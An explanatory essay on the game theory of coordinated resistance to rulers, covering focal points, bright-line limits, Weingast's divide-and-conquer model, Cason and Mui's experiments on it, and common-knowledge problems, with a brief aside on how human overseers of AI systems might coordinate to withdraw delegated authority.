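# Bright lines and coordinated resistance: why people stop some abuses of power and not others

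## Why is resisting a ruler a coordination problem?

The coordination theory of limited government, from political economy, tries to explain what keeps rulers within limits. A ruler is whoever holds governing power, such as a monarch, a president or a governing party. A ruler commits a transgression by breaking a limit on that power or by taking from others something that is protected. Written constitutions forbid many transgressions, but they can't enforce themselves. According to the theory, a limit holds only if enough citizens, officials or soldiers would refuse to go along when a ruler crosses it, and each of them will refuse only if they expect the others to refuse too. The theory took shape between about 1960 and 1997, mostly through game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

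### Why rulers need compliance

A ruler has little force in person. He relies on officials to collect taxes, on most people to pay them, and on police officers to clear a square when he orders it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume marvelled at "the easiness with which the many are governed by the few", since the many are always stronger. His answer was that governors have nothing to support them except opinion, above all the belief that government brings a general advantage. Galligan and Versteeg (2013) build on this answer in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*. In their account, people normally acquiesce, which means they treat the system as a power structure they happen to live in and comply because it is practical, whether or not they approve of it.

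Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* uses a fable to explain why people obey a ruler whom most of them would like to be rid of. Every day, the inhabitants of an island meet in random pairs, and each pair finds a prize. Either person may claim it or leave. If both claim it, they fight and both end up worse off. Each morning, a leader announces who should claim the prize in each pair. The leader has no police, but everyone obeys, because an islander who claims the other person's prize will have to fight for it. The islanders could pick the leader in almost any way, even by a chess tournament, as long as they all know who it is. Myerson points out that the same logic can sustain an unfair arrangement, in which a bully takes everything and everyone else gives way.

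Real rulers also punish people who resist. If only one clerk refuses an unlawful order, that clerk loses the job, a colleague signs the paper the same afternoon, and the order goes through. If most of the clerks refuse on the same day, the ruler cannot replace them all, and each runs a smaller risk. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, wrote of "the immunity that goes with action in large numbers". A situation in which each person wants to act only if enough others do is a coordination problem.

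### Ten people and one loss

Coordinated resistance can be fragile. Suppose a ruler is about to take something worth 6 from each of ten people. The ruler backs down only if all ten resist. If even one holds back, everyone loses the 6. Anyone who resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance works.

Any one of the ten who stays out loses 6 for certain. Someone who joins loses 1 regardless, and avoids losing the 6 only if the other nine join too. If *q* is the chance that they do, joining is better than staying out by 6*q* − 1 on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than 1/6, or about 17%.

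Each person should resist only if the chance that all nine others join is more than one in six. If each of the nine joins with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them join is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so nobody should resist. Raising the probability to 0.9 raises that chance to about 39%, which is enough for everybody to resist. The tipping point is near 0.82. The loss and the burden of resisting are the same in both cases, and all ten people would be 5 better off if they resisted together, so a modest change in what they expect of one another determines whether the ruler gets away with it.

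If the example had a hundred people and still required all of them to act, everyone would have to be about 98% sure of each other person. A strike or boycott can usually succeed even if some people don't join, so people can be less sure of one another, but each person's choice still depends on a guess about what the rest will do.

Game theorists describe the possible outcomes of such a situation as equilibria. Myerson defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of everyone's behavior that each person would rationally follow if they believed the others would too. "All ten resist" is an equilibrium because anyone who expects the nine others to resist gains by joining them. "Nobody resists" is also an equilibrium because anyone who expects the others to stay at home would lose 1 by resisting. All ten prefer the first outcome, but none of them can bring it about alone. Something other than the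 payoffs must determine which of the two happens.

### Focal points

Schelling approached this problem by asking how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Suppose a husband and wife lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other is likely to go, but the other is reasoning the same way, so guessing at habits does not help much. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other also expects them both to go there. A focal point is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

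He tried a series of such puzzles on about forty people, a sample he described as unscientific. Asked to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner said the same, 36 chose heads and 6 tails. His most famous question told people to meet a stranger in New York City, with no agreed place or hour. More than half picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Their answer reflected where they lived, around New Haven, Connecticut. In an interview with Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, he explained that Yale students in the 1950s met their dates in New York, where every train from New England came into Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer. A focal point therefore depends on a group's particular history, and one group's obvious choice may mean nothing to another.

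Uniqueness matters as much as prominence. When Schelling asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all matched, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. In a starker example from Myerson, strangers sit in a circle and each writes down one player's name. If all the names match, everyone wins money. Just before they write, someone walks in and puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but it gives everyone a reason to expect everyone else to write that player's name.

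These puzzles depend on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A crown would help the players little if each had seen it in secret. Similarly, ten people may each be convinced that a ruler has gone too far and still do nothing, because none of them can tell that the other nine agree.

Schelling himself extended this idea to revolts. Where the authorities can easily remove leaders, he argued, a revolt needs a signal so clear that everyone can be sure everyone else reads it the same way. He thought that "incidents" give mobs this signal. Without one, people may not act at all, because they are safe only if they know when to act together. Meeting at a railway station carries no danger, though, so success in a parlour game like this is weak evidence about what frightened people do.

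### Bright lines and vague standards

Limits on power can also serve as focal points. A bright line is a limit so clear that everyone can tell whether a ruler has crossed it and expects others to see the same. "No president may serve a third term" comes close, but "No president may abuse the office" is too vague. If a president dismisses a prosecutor, one citizen may see an abuse, another may see a routine personnel decision, and a third may see an abuse but doubt that many others will. In the ten-person example, the third citizen's doubts are enough to make the resistance fail.

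Schelling explained how clear limits work in bargaining and war, using poison gas as his main example. The belligerents of the Second World War kept to "no gas" with hardly any formal negotiation. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, and the possible answers differ only by degree. He argued similarly that a negotiator who comes down from a demand of 60 per cent can hold at 50, but at 49 the other side will expect further concessions. There may be no deep justification for stopping at 50, but the negotiator can ask, "If not here, where?" In one of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each had to choose a front line without communicating, knowing that overlapping claims meant battle. Most players on both sides chose the river, and the other fifteen drew fourteen different lines.

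In the example of the ten resisters, a shared cue greatly raises the chance that the other nine all act. That chance was 13% when each person had an 80% chance of acting and decided separately. If all nine instead take their cue from a single visible event, so that they either act together or stay home together, the chance that all nine act is also 80%, far above the one in six that joining requires.

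Extra information can also make an obvious answer less obvious. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking to each other, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most respondents fell back on an even split. The extra facts, which he called noise, had obscured the proportional answer. He noted that a bargainer who dislikes the obvious outcome can deliberately multiply definitions until no outcome is obvious. A ruler could use the same method to blur a limit.

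Under this theory, people may resist even a small breach. Myerson imagines two neighbours who gather fruit in a field with an old fence across it, each keeping to one side. One bush has grown through the fence. The neighbours may fight over that bush every day, even though they lose more by fighting than its fruit is worth, because if either gives it up, the other will expect them to surrender everywhere else. In this example, the size of the breach matters less than whether it falls on a boundary that both sides recognise.

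### Coordination and free riding

In a coordination problem, a person wants to join if the others do, while a free rider prefers to stay out even then. People often confuse the two problems, which call for different remedies.

The ten-person example becomes a free-rider problem if resistance no longer has to be unanimous and each resister instead reduces everybody's loss by 0.6. Ten resisters still eliminate the whole loss of 6, but each still gives up 1 to take part and gains only 0.6 from their own participation. If the other nine resist, a person who joins them ends up 5 better off than if nobody had resisted, while a person who stays home ends up 5.4 better off. Everyone does better by staying out whatever the others do, so "nobody resists" is the only equilibrium.

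Free riders need rewards, penalties or some private wish to take part; better information about other people's intentions isn't enough. Myerson stresses that a focal point works only if it directs people to an equilibrium. If players in the crown game instead earned money whenever someone wrote their own name, each would write his own, even if another player wore the crown. In the interview with Steelman, Schelling gave the example of the hockey players of his day, who might all have wanted a rule requiring helmets even though none would wear one alone.

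Actual resistance usually involves both a coordination problem and a free-rider problem. The first version of the example ruled out free riding because its unanimity rule made every person necessary. In a crowd of a million, no one person is necessary, so a citizen who is sure the crowd will win can let others march. A bright line may persuade people that enough others will turn out, but it gives that citizen no reason to join them. How much this limits the coordination theory depends on how often people stay home because they doubt others will turn out, and how often because staying home is easier.

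### From focal points to constitutions

Schelling remarked in passing that constitutional legitimacy can rally popular support in times of anarchy. The political theorist Russell Hardin developed this remark into a theory. In 1989 he argued, as Myerson summarises him, that any political system is one of many possible equilibria of a more basic game in which people settle on a constitution. He was arguing against the old idea of a social contract. In *Contractarianism*, Hardin (1990) says that ordinary contracts mostly govern exchanges with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating. Such contracts need an enforcer, usually the state. In *Social Yes; Contract No*, Hardin (2014) adds that a constitution has no outside enforcer. It lasts because, once people have settled on it, most of them do better by going along than by trying to move everyone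 to new rules. In *Constitutional Stability*, Ordeshook credits Hardin with this shift from treating a constitution as a contract to treating it as a coordinating device, and builds his own account of stable constitutions on it.

The expectations that help citizens hold a ruler to a good constitution also make a bad one hard to change. Hardin observed that anyone who goes against an established convention suffers for it, even if nobody sets out to punish them. Galligan and Versteeg concede that the thesis is a definition of a successful constitution, not a claim to test against cases. If officials do not govern by the constitution's terms, or the people do not acquiesce, coordination has failed by definition. Galligan and Versteeg leave it to further research to determine when people acquiesce.

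Hardin mainly explained why the public goes along. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) asked why a ruler would respect limits. He treated policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens, whose different positions make it hard for them to agree without help. His answer was that a limit can be self-enforcing, meaning that the ruler respects it because breaking it would provoke enough resistance to leave the ruler worse off.

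A ruler who faces such a limit might try to get round it through incrementalism, gathering power in a series of small steps. The first question the theory raises is why these steps succeed when they do. If people resist together only at a line they all recognise, a step that crosses no such line may meet little resistance. Small steps may also succeed for other reasons, for example because each one harms its victims too little to be worth a fight.

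People have begun to delegate authority to AI systems, giving them power to decide or act that can in principle be withdrawn. Withdrawing it is up to the systems' overseers: the developers, users, regulators and courts able to restrict or stop them. Where no single overseer can do this alone, each has to judge whether the others will act too. It is an open question whether they would have any clear line to act on.

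## How does the standard model of joint resistance work, and does it hold in the laboratory?

In the example of the ten people, the ruler took the same amount from everyone, so all ten wanted the same outcome. Real rulers can choose whom to take from, and they can pay some people out of what they take from others. Weingast built that choice into his model of resistance. He came to the subject through economic development, arguing in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1995) that thriving markets need a state with limited power to confiscate wealth. He gave federalism much of the credit for protecting markets in England and the United States. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) starts from a society made up of a sovereign, who controls the government, and two citizens.

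### One ruler and two citizens

In the game, the ruler first decides whether to leave both citizens alone, take from one of them or take from both. The citizens, A and B, see what he has done, and each then resists or acquiesces without knowing what the other will choose. A transgression fails only if both resist.

The economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, set payoffs for the game so that people could play it for money. If the ruler takes nothing, he gets 6 and each citizen gets 8. When he takes 6 from a citizen, he gains only 3, because confiscation destroys half. Resisting costs a citizen 1, whether or not it works. If the ruler takes from only one citizen, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other.

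That last tactic, divide and conquer, means harming one group and sharing the proceeds with another so that the two do not resist together. The beneficiary, the person or group that gains, might be a favoured region, an army or the voters of a president's own party. Cason and Mui mention Mobutu, who kept power in the Congo this way while his policies impoverished the country.

| What the ruler does | Payoffs unless both resist (ruler, A, B) | Payoffs if both resist (ruler, A, B) |
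|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, pays A | 8, 9, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

A citizen who resists alone ends up with 1 less than the middle column gives.

When both citizens resist, the ruler loses his ordinary payoff of 6 as well as what he took, as if he had lost office. Everyone ends up with less than if he had taken nothing. The three players have 22 between them when the ruler takes nothing, 19 when he takes from one citizen, 16 when he takes from both, and 14 when the citizens bring him down. Citizens do best when they are willing to resist together but the ruler gives them no reason to.

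### Why a single round favours the ruler

The way to solve the game is to start with the citizens' choices and work back to the ruler's.

Suppose he has taken from both citizens. A citizen who acquiesces has 2. A citizen who resists has 7 if the other also resists, and 1 otherwise. The loss of 6 and the cost of 1 are the same as in the example of the ten people, so the tipping point is again one in six. "Both resist" and "both acquiesce" are therefore equilibria.

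Suppose he has taken from A and paid B. If B acquiesces, she ends up with 9 whatever A does. If she resists, she ends up with 7 when A joins her and 8 when A does not. So she acquiesces, and A, who can foresee this, has no reason to pay 1 for a protest that will fail.

B would stay out even without the bribe. If the ruler kept all 3 for himself, she would have 8 by staying out and 7 by helping A to defeat him. The bribe matters only when B has some further reason to resist, such as sympathy for A or a fear of being next.

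The ruler can therefore count on a payoff of 8 if he divides the citizens, compared with 6 if he leaves them alone. If he expects them to give in when he takes from both, he does so and gets 12. If he expects them to resist that, he takes from only one. If the game is played once by people who care only about their own payoffs, it has three equilibria: an attack on both that nobody resists, an attack on A alone, and an attack on B alone. "No transgression" is not an equilibrium, because a ruler who leaves the citizens alone can always gain 2 by dividing them.

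A ruler who is unsure how the citizens will react has to consider how likely they are to resist together. Attacking both gives him more on average than not attacking if they resist together less than half the time, because a successful attack gives him 12 and not attacking gives him 6. Divide and conquer gives him more only if they resist together less than a quarter of the time. Citizens can therefore deter divide and conquer by resisting it less often, but they have much less reason to resist it.

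### How repetition can sustain a limit

Weingast's solution depends on rulers and citizens interacting repeatedly, as they usually do. It uses trigger strategies, in which a player behaves one way until somebody breaks the pattern, then changes permanently. In Cason and Mui's description, each citizen resists every transgression, including one against the other citizen, as long as the other has always done the same. Once one citizen fails to resist, the other never resists again, and the ruler takes from both in every later round.

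Under these strategies, B has a reason to turn down the bribe. Suppose the ruler takes from A, and A resists. B gets 9 this round if she acquiesces and 7 if she helps, so betraying A gains her 2. But from the next round on, she gets 2 a round instead of 8. Let *δ* be the weight she puts on a payoff one round away, compared with the same payoff now. The present value of losing 6 in every future round is then 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 2 whenever *δ* is greater than 1/4, the threshold Cason and Mui give. B therefore has a reason to help if she expects her own protection to depend on what she does for A, even if she is not very patient and does not care about A.

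A ruler who faces two such citizens gets 0 from any transgression and 6 from behaving, so he behaves, which makes the limit self-enforcing. The threat behind it is credible because once each citizen expects the other to give way, giving way is the best either can do. In this equilibrium nobody resists, because the ruler never transgresses.

Repetition also allows many other equilibria. In one that Cason and Mui describe, the ruler takes from A in every round, whatever has happened before, and the citizens resist only if he attacks both of them. No one can gain by being the only one to depart from this pattern. A gets 2 each round and B gets 9, compared with the 8 she would get if the ruler kept to the limit. B is therefore better off with the abuse, whereas the ten people in the earlier example all preferred the outcome in which they resisted.

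But she prefers this only while she is confident that she won't become the victim. If the ruler has a chance *p* of making her the victim in a given round, divide and conquer gives her 9 − 7*p* on average. Once *p* is greater than 1/7, or about 14%, that is less than the 8 she would get from a ruler who leaves everyone alone.

### Pacts, constitutions and the revolution of 1688

Something has to move citizens from one equilibrium to another, and Weingast proposes constitutions and elite pacts, which are agreements between the leaders of rival groups. Econlib, an economics website, quotes him as writing that enforcing a constitution requires "the construction of a focal solution, typically through a pact". A pact can list the acts that both sides will treat as transgressions, whichever side suffers them. If a pact works, it does so by giving each side reason to expect the other's help. A fixed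 election date or a term limit may work in much the same way.

In the same passage, Weingast argues that successful constitutions "lower the stakes of politics" and that constitutions are more likely to last if they protect what citizens hold dear. People whose land and church are safe even if they lose an election have less need of a ruler who will attack the other side first.

One reason a ruler might accept such limits is that they can help him win power. In Myerson's model, leaders competing for power need supporters, who know that a leader will be tempted not to pay what he owes them once he has won. An absolute leader, who answers to nobody, can credibly recruit only limited support. A leader can recruit more if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down, because they can then believe his promises. Such a court protects the leader's backers, but not necessarily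 anyone else.

Weingast observes in his 2005 article that constitutions often come out of crises. His main English example is the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. In the early 1680s the Whigs tried to keep James, the Catholic brother of King Charles II, from inheriting the throne, while the Tories defended his right to it. Charles retaliated by having his lawyers challenge the charters of English towns. New charters let the crown remove Whigs from the town governments, many of which controlled seats in Parliament, and Tories took their places. In the model's terms, the Whigs were the victims, and the Tories were beneficiaries who acquiesced.

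James became king in 1685. The Tories, who were mostly loyal to the Church of England, would not help him repeal the laws against Catholics, so he dismissed many of them from local office and courted some of the Crown's former opponents in their place. This attempt to swap victims and beneficiaries failed. In June 1688 seven prominent men from both parties invited James's Protestant son-in-law, the Dutch prince William of Orange, to intervene. William landed in November, many of James's officers changed sides, and the king fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws, raise taxes or keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

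The Glorious Revolution fits the model closely. The Tories put up with attacks on the Whigs until they had reason to think they might be next, and the settlement then named specific acts that both parties could recognise as transgressions. But it is weak evidence for the model. Weingast chose the case to illustrate a theory, and William brought a foreign army, so the English did not have to defeat their king by refusing to cooperate. The revolution also happened only once, so we can't test how events would have differed without the Bill of Rights or with a more cunning James, whereas an experiment can vary one condition at a time.

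### Strangers playing the game once

Cason and Mui's first experiment, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), tested whether talking could help the citizens. Students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia played the game. In the basic version, the experimenters randomly reshuffled the groups of three before every round, so each round was close to a single encounter. The instructions did not mention rulers or resistance. One person chose an "earnings square", and the other two each chose X or Y.

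When the citizens could not communicate, rulers left both of them alone in only 7% of cases, close to the zero expected if everyone were purely self-interested. In versions where the citizens could exchange messages about whether they meant to resist, that share rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether they sent the messages before or after the ruler chose. In theory, the messages should have made no difference because they were not binding. A beneficiary can promise to help, but she still does better by taking the money, and everyone knows it.

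The most likely explanation is that some people will give up money to stop an injustice from which they profit. In the later paper, Cason and Mui model this by dividing players into those who care only about their own earnings and those who also dislike seeing a transgressing ruler prosper. Players cannot tell which kind the others are. A beneficiary of the second kind will resist if she thinks it likely enough that the victim will too. If there are enough such people, joint resistance by the victim and a beneficiary of this kind becomes an equilibrium even in a single round, but joint acquiescence remains one as well. This turns divide and conquer back into a coordination problem, in which a short message may help.

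### Keeping the same groups together

The 2012 paper reports a much larger experiment on repetition, with 522 participants, 144 of whom had taken part in the 2007 study. Each played at least 48 rounds in the same role, and most earned between US$25 and US$40 at Purdue or A$30 and A$60 at Monash. Some groups stayed together for 50 rounds and others for eight. In a third arrangement, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and broke up the groups if it landed on eight, so groups lasted eight rounds on average but nobody knew which round would be the last. The groups that changed every round served as the baseline. Each arrangement had one version without messages and one in which the citizens saw what the ruler did and then privately told each other whether they intended to resist.

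The theory did well on one point, that joint resistance would deter rulers from taking from both citizens. Nearly half of all attempts to do so came in the first ten rounds, and the citizens jointly resisted 69% of those early attacks. At that rate, a ruler who attacks both earns less than 4 on average, compared with 6 if he attacks neither. Rulers learned this quickly, and after the tenth round 95.5% of transgressions were divide and conquer.

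The next table gives the averages after the first 20 rounds. "Joint resistance" is the share of divide-and-conquer attacks that both citizens resisted.

| How long groups stayed together | Rounds with a transgression, no messages | Rounds with a transgression, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
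| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die showed eight | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition alone clearly reduced transgressions in groups that played 50 rounds, but only marginally in groups that played eight, and not detectably in groups where a die roll gave a 7/8 chance of another round. If players weigh future rounds by the chance of reaching them, 7/8 is far above the 1/4 that Weingast's trigger strategies require. An equilibrium in which every ruler respected the limit was therefore possible in the die-roll groups, but rulers broke the limit in 87.9% of rounds.

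The table also helps explain why they kept trying to divide and conquer. The strategy stops being worthwhile when citizens jointly resist about a quarter of the time, and without messages, joint resistance averaged less than 15% in every arrangement. Victims resisted roughly 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the arrangement, but beneficiaries resisted only about 10% to 30%.

Transgression rates differed widely between groups playing under identical rules. They ran from 40.4% to 100% among the six sessions with the die and no messages, and from 10% to 94.4% among those with messages and 50 rounds together. One would expect this in a game with several equilibria, where some groups happen to settle on a good one and others on a bad one. Because results varied so much and each average covers only six to eight sessions, some fairly large gaps in the table might be due to chance.

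### The ruler can use repetition too

Weingast considered how repetition lets citizens reward and punish each other. Cason and Mui correct this account by pointing out that repetition gives the ruler the same power, since a ruler who remembers what happened can punish a beneficiary who refuses to go along.

Suppose that in the first round the ruler takes from A and pays B, but B joins A in resisting and the attack fails. In the second round he takes from B and offers the payment to A. If A also has principles, she resists and the ruler gives up, but if she cares only about money, she accepts and he keeps taking from B for the rest of the game. B may therefore end up with 2 a round instead of 9 because she supported A in the first round. She should take that risk only if she is patient and fairly sure that A has principles, and in the first round she knows almost nothing about A.

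Players in the ruler's role discovered this tactic on their own. Cason and Mui looked at the eight-round games in which the ruler transgressed in at least six rounds. In nine of them, the beneficiary alone had resisted a first-round attack, and in eight of those the ruler attacked her next. In another 13, both citizens had resisted the first attack, and in ten of those the ruler attacked the former beneficiary next.

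Yet when a ruler gave up divide and conquer, a beneficiary had usually resisted. In 30 of the eight-round games, the ruler tried divide and conquer at some point but left both citizens alone in the last round and in at least half of the rounds overall. A beneficiary had resisted in 26 of the 30. Because these games were selected by how they ended, the counts alone cannot show what caused the ending. A statistical analysis of all the repeated games provides stronger evidence. When a beneficiary resisted, the odds that the ruler would switch victims more than doubled, and so did the odds that he would stop transgressing. Resistance by the victim made no detectable difference to either outcome. Rulers seem to have expected victims to resist and to have based their decisions on what the beneficiaries did.

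Joint resistance was also more common early in a game. Among the groups with messages whose games ended by a die roll, citizens jointly resisted 33.0% of attacks in the first three rounds and 16.3% afterwards. In the eight-round groups, the figures were 26.4% and 11.3%. By the later rounds, citizens who could rely on each other had mostly stopped the ruler already, and the rest had given up. That pattern fits Cason and Mui's account, in which people learn about each other by taking risks. In Weingast's equilibrium, the ruler would not attack at all.

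The clearest evidence for the correction comes from six further sessions in which groups of three again stayed together for eight rounds without messages, but the experimenters randomly reassigned the labels "Person 2" and "Person 3" in every round. A ruler could see that a beneficiary had resisted but could not tell which of the two people she was in the next round. The share of attacks that beneficiaries resisted rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. The experimenters had removed only the ruler's ability to retaliate against a particular person, leaving the payoffs and the clarity of the transgression unchanged.

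### Messages

Letting the citizens send each other what was in effect a one-word message reduced transgressions in all four arrangements, though the evidence is weaker for the eight-round groups than for the others. In groups that met only once, messages lowered the transgression rate to 75.3%, which is not reliably different from the 67.4% in groups that played 50 rounds without messages.

The content of the messages shows whose word counted. Adding up the four arrangements gives 2,312 divide-and-conquer attacks in which the citizens could communicate:

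| Who said they would resist | Number of attacks | Share in which both then resisted | Range across the four arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% | 0% |
| Victim only | 1,107 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.7% |
| Beneficiary only | 173 | 19% | 11.5% to 33.3% |
| Both | 571 | 59% | 48.2% to 69.6% |

Victims said they would resist in nearly three-quarters of these attacks, but this alone had almost no effect, since everyone already knew the victim was unhappy. A beneficiary's promise to resist was more informative because beneficiaries made one in only about a third of cases. Even when both citizens promised to resist, at least one of them broke that promise about 40% of the time.

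People who promise to resist are presumably more willing to do so anyway, so we cannot tell from this table alone whether messages changed anyone's behaviour. Comparing the versions with and without messages is a better test, and joint resistance also rose with messages in every arrangement. Messages reduced wasted effort too, as the share of attacks in which only one of the two citizens resisted was 28% to 42% without them and 22% to 29% with them. A victim who learns that the beneficiary will not help can choose not to resist and keep the 1 she would have spent.

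Free conversation had a far larger effect. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) let the citizens write whatever they liked to each other. Joint resistance rose to 58%, from 15% under more restricted messages. They also tested whether the increase came from having several chances to state and revise intentions, and concluded that the freedom to write in one's own words mattered more. Under the payoffs given earlier, a ruler who meets joint resistance 58% of the time would average less than 4 from divide and conquer and would do better to leave both citizens alone. The result is striking because the beneficiary has nothing material to gain by resisting. Strangers evidently give each other more confidence when they can say why something is unfair, and whether they really mean to act, than when they can only tick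 a box.

Communication helps citizens much less if the ruler is listening. In some versions of the 2007 experiment, rulers could read the citizens' messages. The citizens wrote different things when they knew this, and the rulers used what they read to choose their victims. Citizens therefore need to see one another without being seen by the ruler, which a public square does not allow. Cason and Mui suggest that this is why autocrats want to see who is talking to whom. Their example is China's then-new rule that microblog users had to prove their identity with official documents before posting. They add that even clubs and churches with no interest in politics can threaten a ruler who divides his subjects, because people learn there whom they can trust.

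### What a three-person game leaves out

The participants in these experiments were students who risked only earning less money. Resisting alone cost them 1 out of a payoff of about 8. Real dissenters can lose their jobs or their lives, so resistance could easily be rarer outside the laboratory. It could also be more common, because the students had no country, faith or family to defend, and the neutral instructions gave them little to be angry about.

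Each citizen in Weingast's game represents a group, such as the Whigs or the Tories, whose members must first agree on what to do. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) addressed part of this problem by replacing each individual player with a small team that decided together. Rulers transgressed and citizens resisted at the same rates as when individuals played, and communication again helped to deter the rulers. The earlier results are therefore less likely to have depended on people deciding alone. But a laboratory team can settle its position in a few minutes. Agreement is harder in a political party or a population of millions, which has its own doubters and free riders and which the ruler can divide from within.

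Free riding can weaken resistance in a large crowd, but it hardly arises in a group of three. The attack succeeds unless both citizens resist, so neither can stay safe by leaving the work to the other. A message from one citizen to the other also reaches everyone whose help is needed, whereas in a city of a million it reaches only some of them, and the sender cannot be sure which.

The experiments have a more serious gap as a test of the theory of bright lines, because Cason and Mui never varied how clear the line was. Before deciding whether to resist, both citizens saw exactly which of four listed options the ruler had chosen, with the payoffs printed beside them. They could not disagree about whether a transgression had taken place, and each knew that the other had seen the same thing. The experiments therefore tested how people behave when a line is as clear as it can be, and found that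 they often let the ruler cross it, at least when he paid one of them. The ruler also could not take 1 from a citizen in one round and 1 more in the next, because he had to take either 6 or nothing.

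## What makes a line clear enough for people to act on together?

Outside the laboratory, people must judge for themselves whether an act breaks a limit and guess how others will judge it. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) examines what features rules need before people can rely on them to act together.

Hadfield and Weingast's model has two buyers and a seller, although they note that it fits citizens and a sovereign equally well. The seller sometimes does something that benefits him but harms a buyer. A buyer can punish him only by refusing to trade with him for one period. One buyer's boycott is too weak to change his behaviour, but a boycott by both is enough. The buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, and neither knows the other's opinion. To boycott him together, they need a public authority that sorts his acts into breaches and non-breaches,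 and each must know that the other follows its rulings. A court can be this authority, and Hadfield and Weingast also mention the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland.

### Four conditions

Hadfield and Weingast work out which features of the rules would keep both buyers willing to boycott. For a limit on a ruler, four conditions cover most of their long list.

People must know the limit beforehand. Someone who joins a boycott gives something up now in the hope of better treatment later. The sacrifice makes sense only if the same rules will still apply later and the seller can tell in advance which acts will provoke a boycott. Citizens who decide only afterward that a ruler has gone too far may still punish him, but they gave him no reason to hold back.

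Whether someone has crossed the line must be a yes-or-no question. A buyer who is fairly sure that the seller has cheated still needs to be sure that the other buyer agrees, that he expects her to agree, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rules must therefore be much clearer than they would need to be for one person acting alone. In the example of the ten people, nobody should resist if the limit is so vague that each person independently has only an 80% chance of seeing a breach.

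Everyone must learn of the breach at about the same time, and each person must be able to tell that the others know too. This is the least obvious condition, but game theorists have shown that much depends on it.

The limit must also protect everyone whose help is needed to enforce it. Each buyer gives something up by joining a boycott, so she joins only if the rules forbid enough of what she personally minds. In Weingast's game with two citizens, B stood by A if she gave the next round a weight of more than 1/4, because she would lose 6 a round if the limit collapsed. If the limit mostly protected things she didn't own, and she would lose only 0.6 a round from its collapse, she would stand by A only if the weight were above 10/13, or about 0.77. The English settlement of 1689 met this condition by forbidding acts that either party had reason to fear.

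Gowder (2016), in *The logic of commitment*, uses the same idea to predict that law will last longer if it serves the people with the power to uphold it. In ancient Athens, male citizens had the wealth and arms to make magistrates obey the law. The law protected poor citizens as well as rich ones, but gave no equal rights to women, slaves or resident foreigners, whose help the citizens did not need to enforce it. Gowder also expects limits that protect wider groups to survive more upsets. He imagines a king whose nobles can hold him to the law by themselves until he centralises the army. After that, the nobles need the help of the middle classes, who have little reason to defend privileges that never covered them. Gowder says these claims go beyond his evidence and invites others to test them. He also concedes that large groups are usually harder to coordinate than small ones.

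### Why private knowledge is not enough

People who know the limit, agree on what breaks it and have good reason to defend it may still fail to act because each learned of the breach separately. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the standard example. Two players face one of two possible situations, only one of them finds out which, and they can confirm it to each other only by unreliable messages.

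The example can be adapted to a ruler and two citizens, A and B. Suppose there is a 49% chance that the ruler is about to take from both of them. This is the probability used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only A learns whether he is. If he is, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, and the two computers keep confirming each other's confirmations. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each citizen sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

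As before, if both citizens resist, each ends up 5 better off than if they had given in. This time the ruler imprisons anyone who resists alone, which leaves that person 10 worse off. Resisting is then worthwhile only if the other citizen is more than two-thirds likely to join.

We can solve the game by starting with the person who knows least. If B receives no message, either the ruler is planning nothing or the message got lost. The chance of a plan is only about 9%, so she stays home.

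The next case is A when he knows of the plan but has had no reply to his first message. Either the message got lost, which had a 10% chance, or it arrived and B's reply got lost, which had a 9% chance. There is therefore about a 53% chance that B never heard and is staying at home, and at most a 47% chance that she will join him, so A stays at home as well.

Suppose that B did receive A's message, but her own confirmation has gone unanswered. By the same arithmetic, there is a 53% chance that her confirmation got lost. In that case A is still waiting for an answer to his first message and stays at home, so B stays at home too. The same reasoning applies after every further confirmation. Even after 20, when both know of the plan and each knows that the other knows, neither will act. Better equipment doesn't help, because an unanswered message is always slightly more likely to have been lost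 than its reply.

The result depends on how dangerous it is to act alone. If someone who resists alone loses just 1, as in the earlier examples, A needs only a one-in-six chance that B will join him, so 47% is more than enough. He can act once he has sent a message, and B can act once she has received it. The two can then resist together, though they may still fail to do so. Private messages may be enough where the penalty for a failed protest is light, but they are much less useful where it is prison or death.

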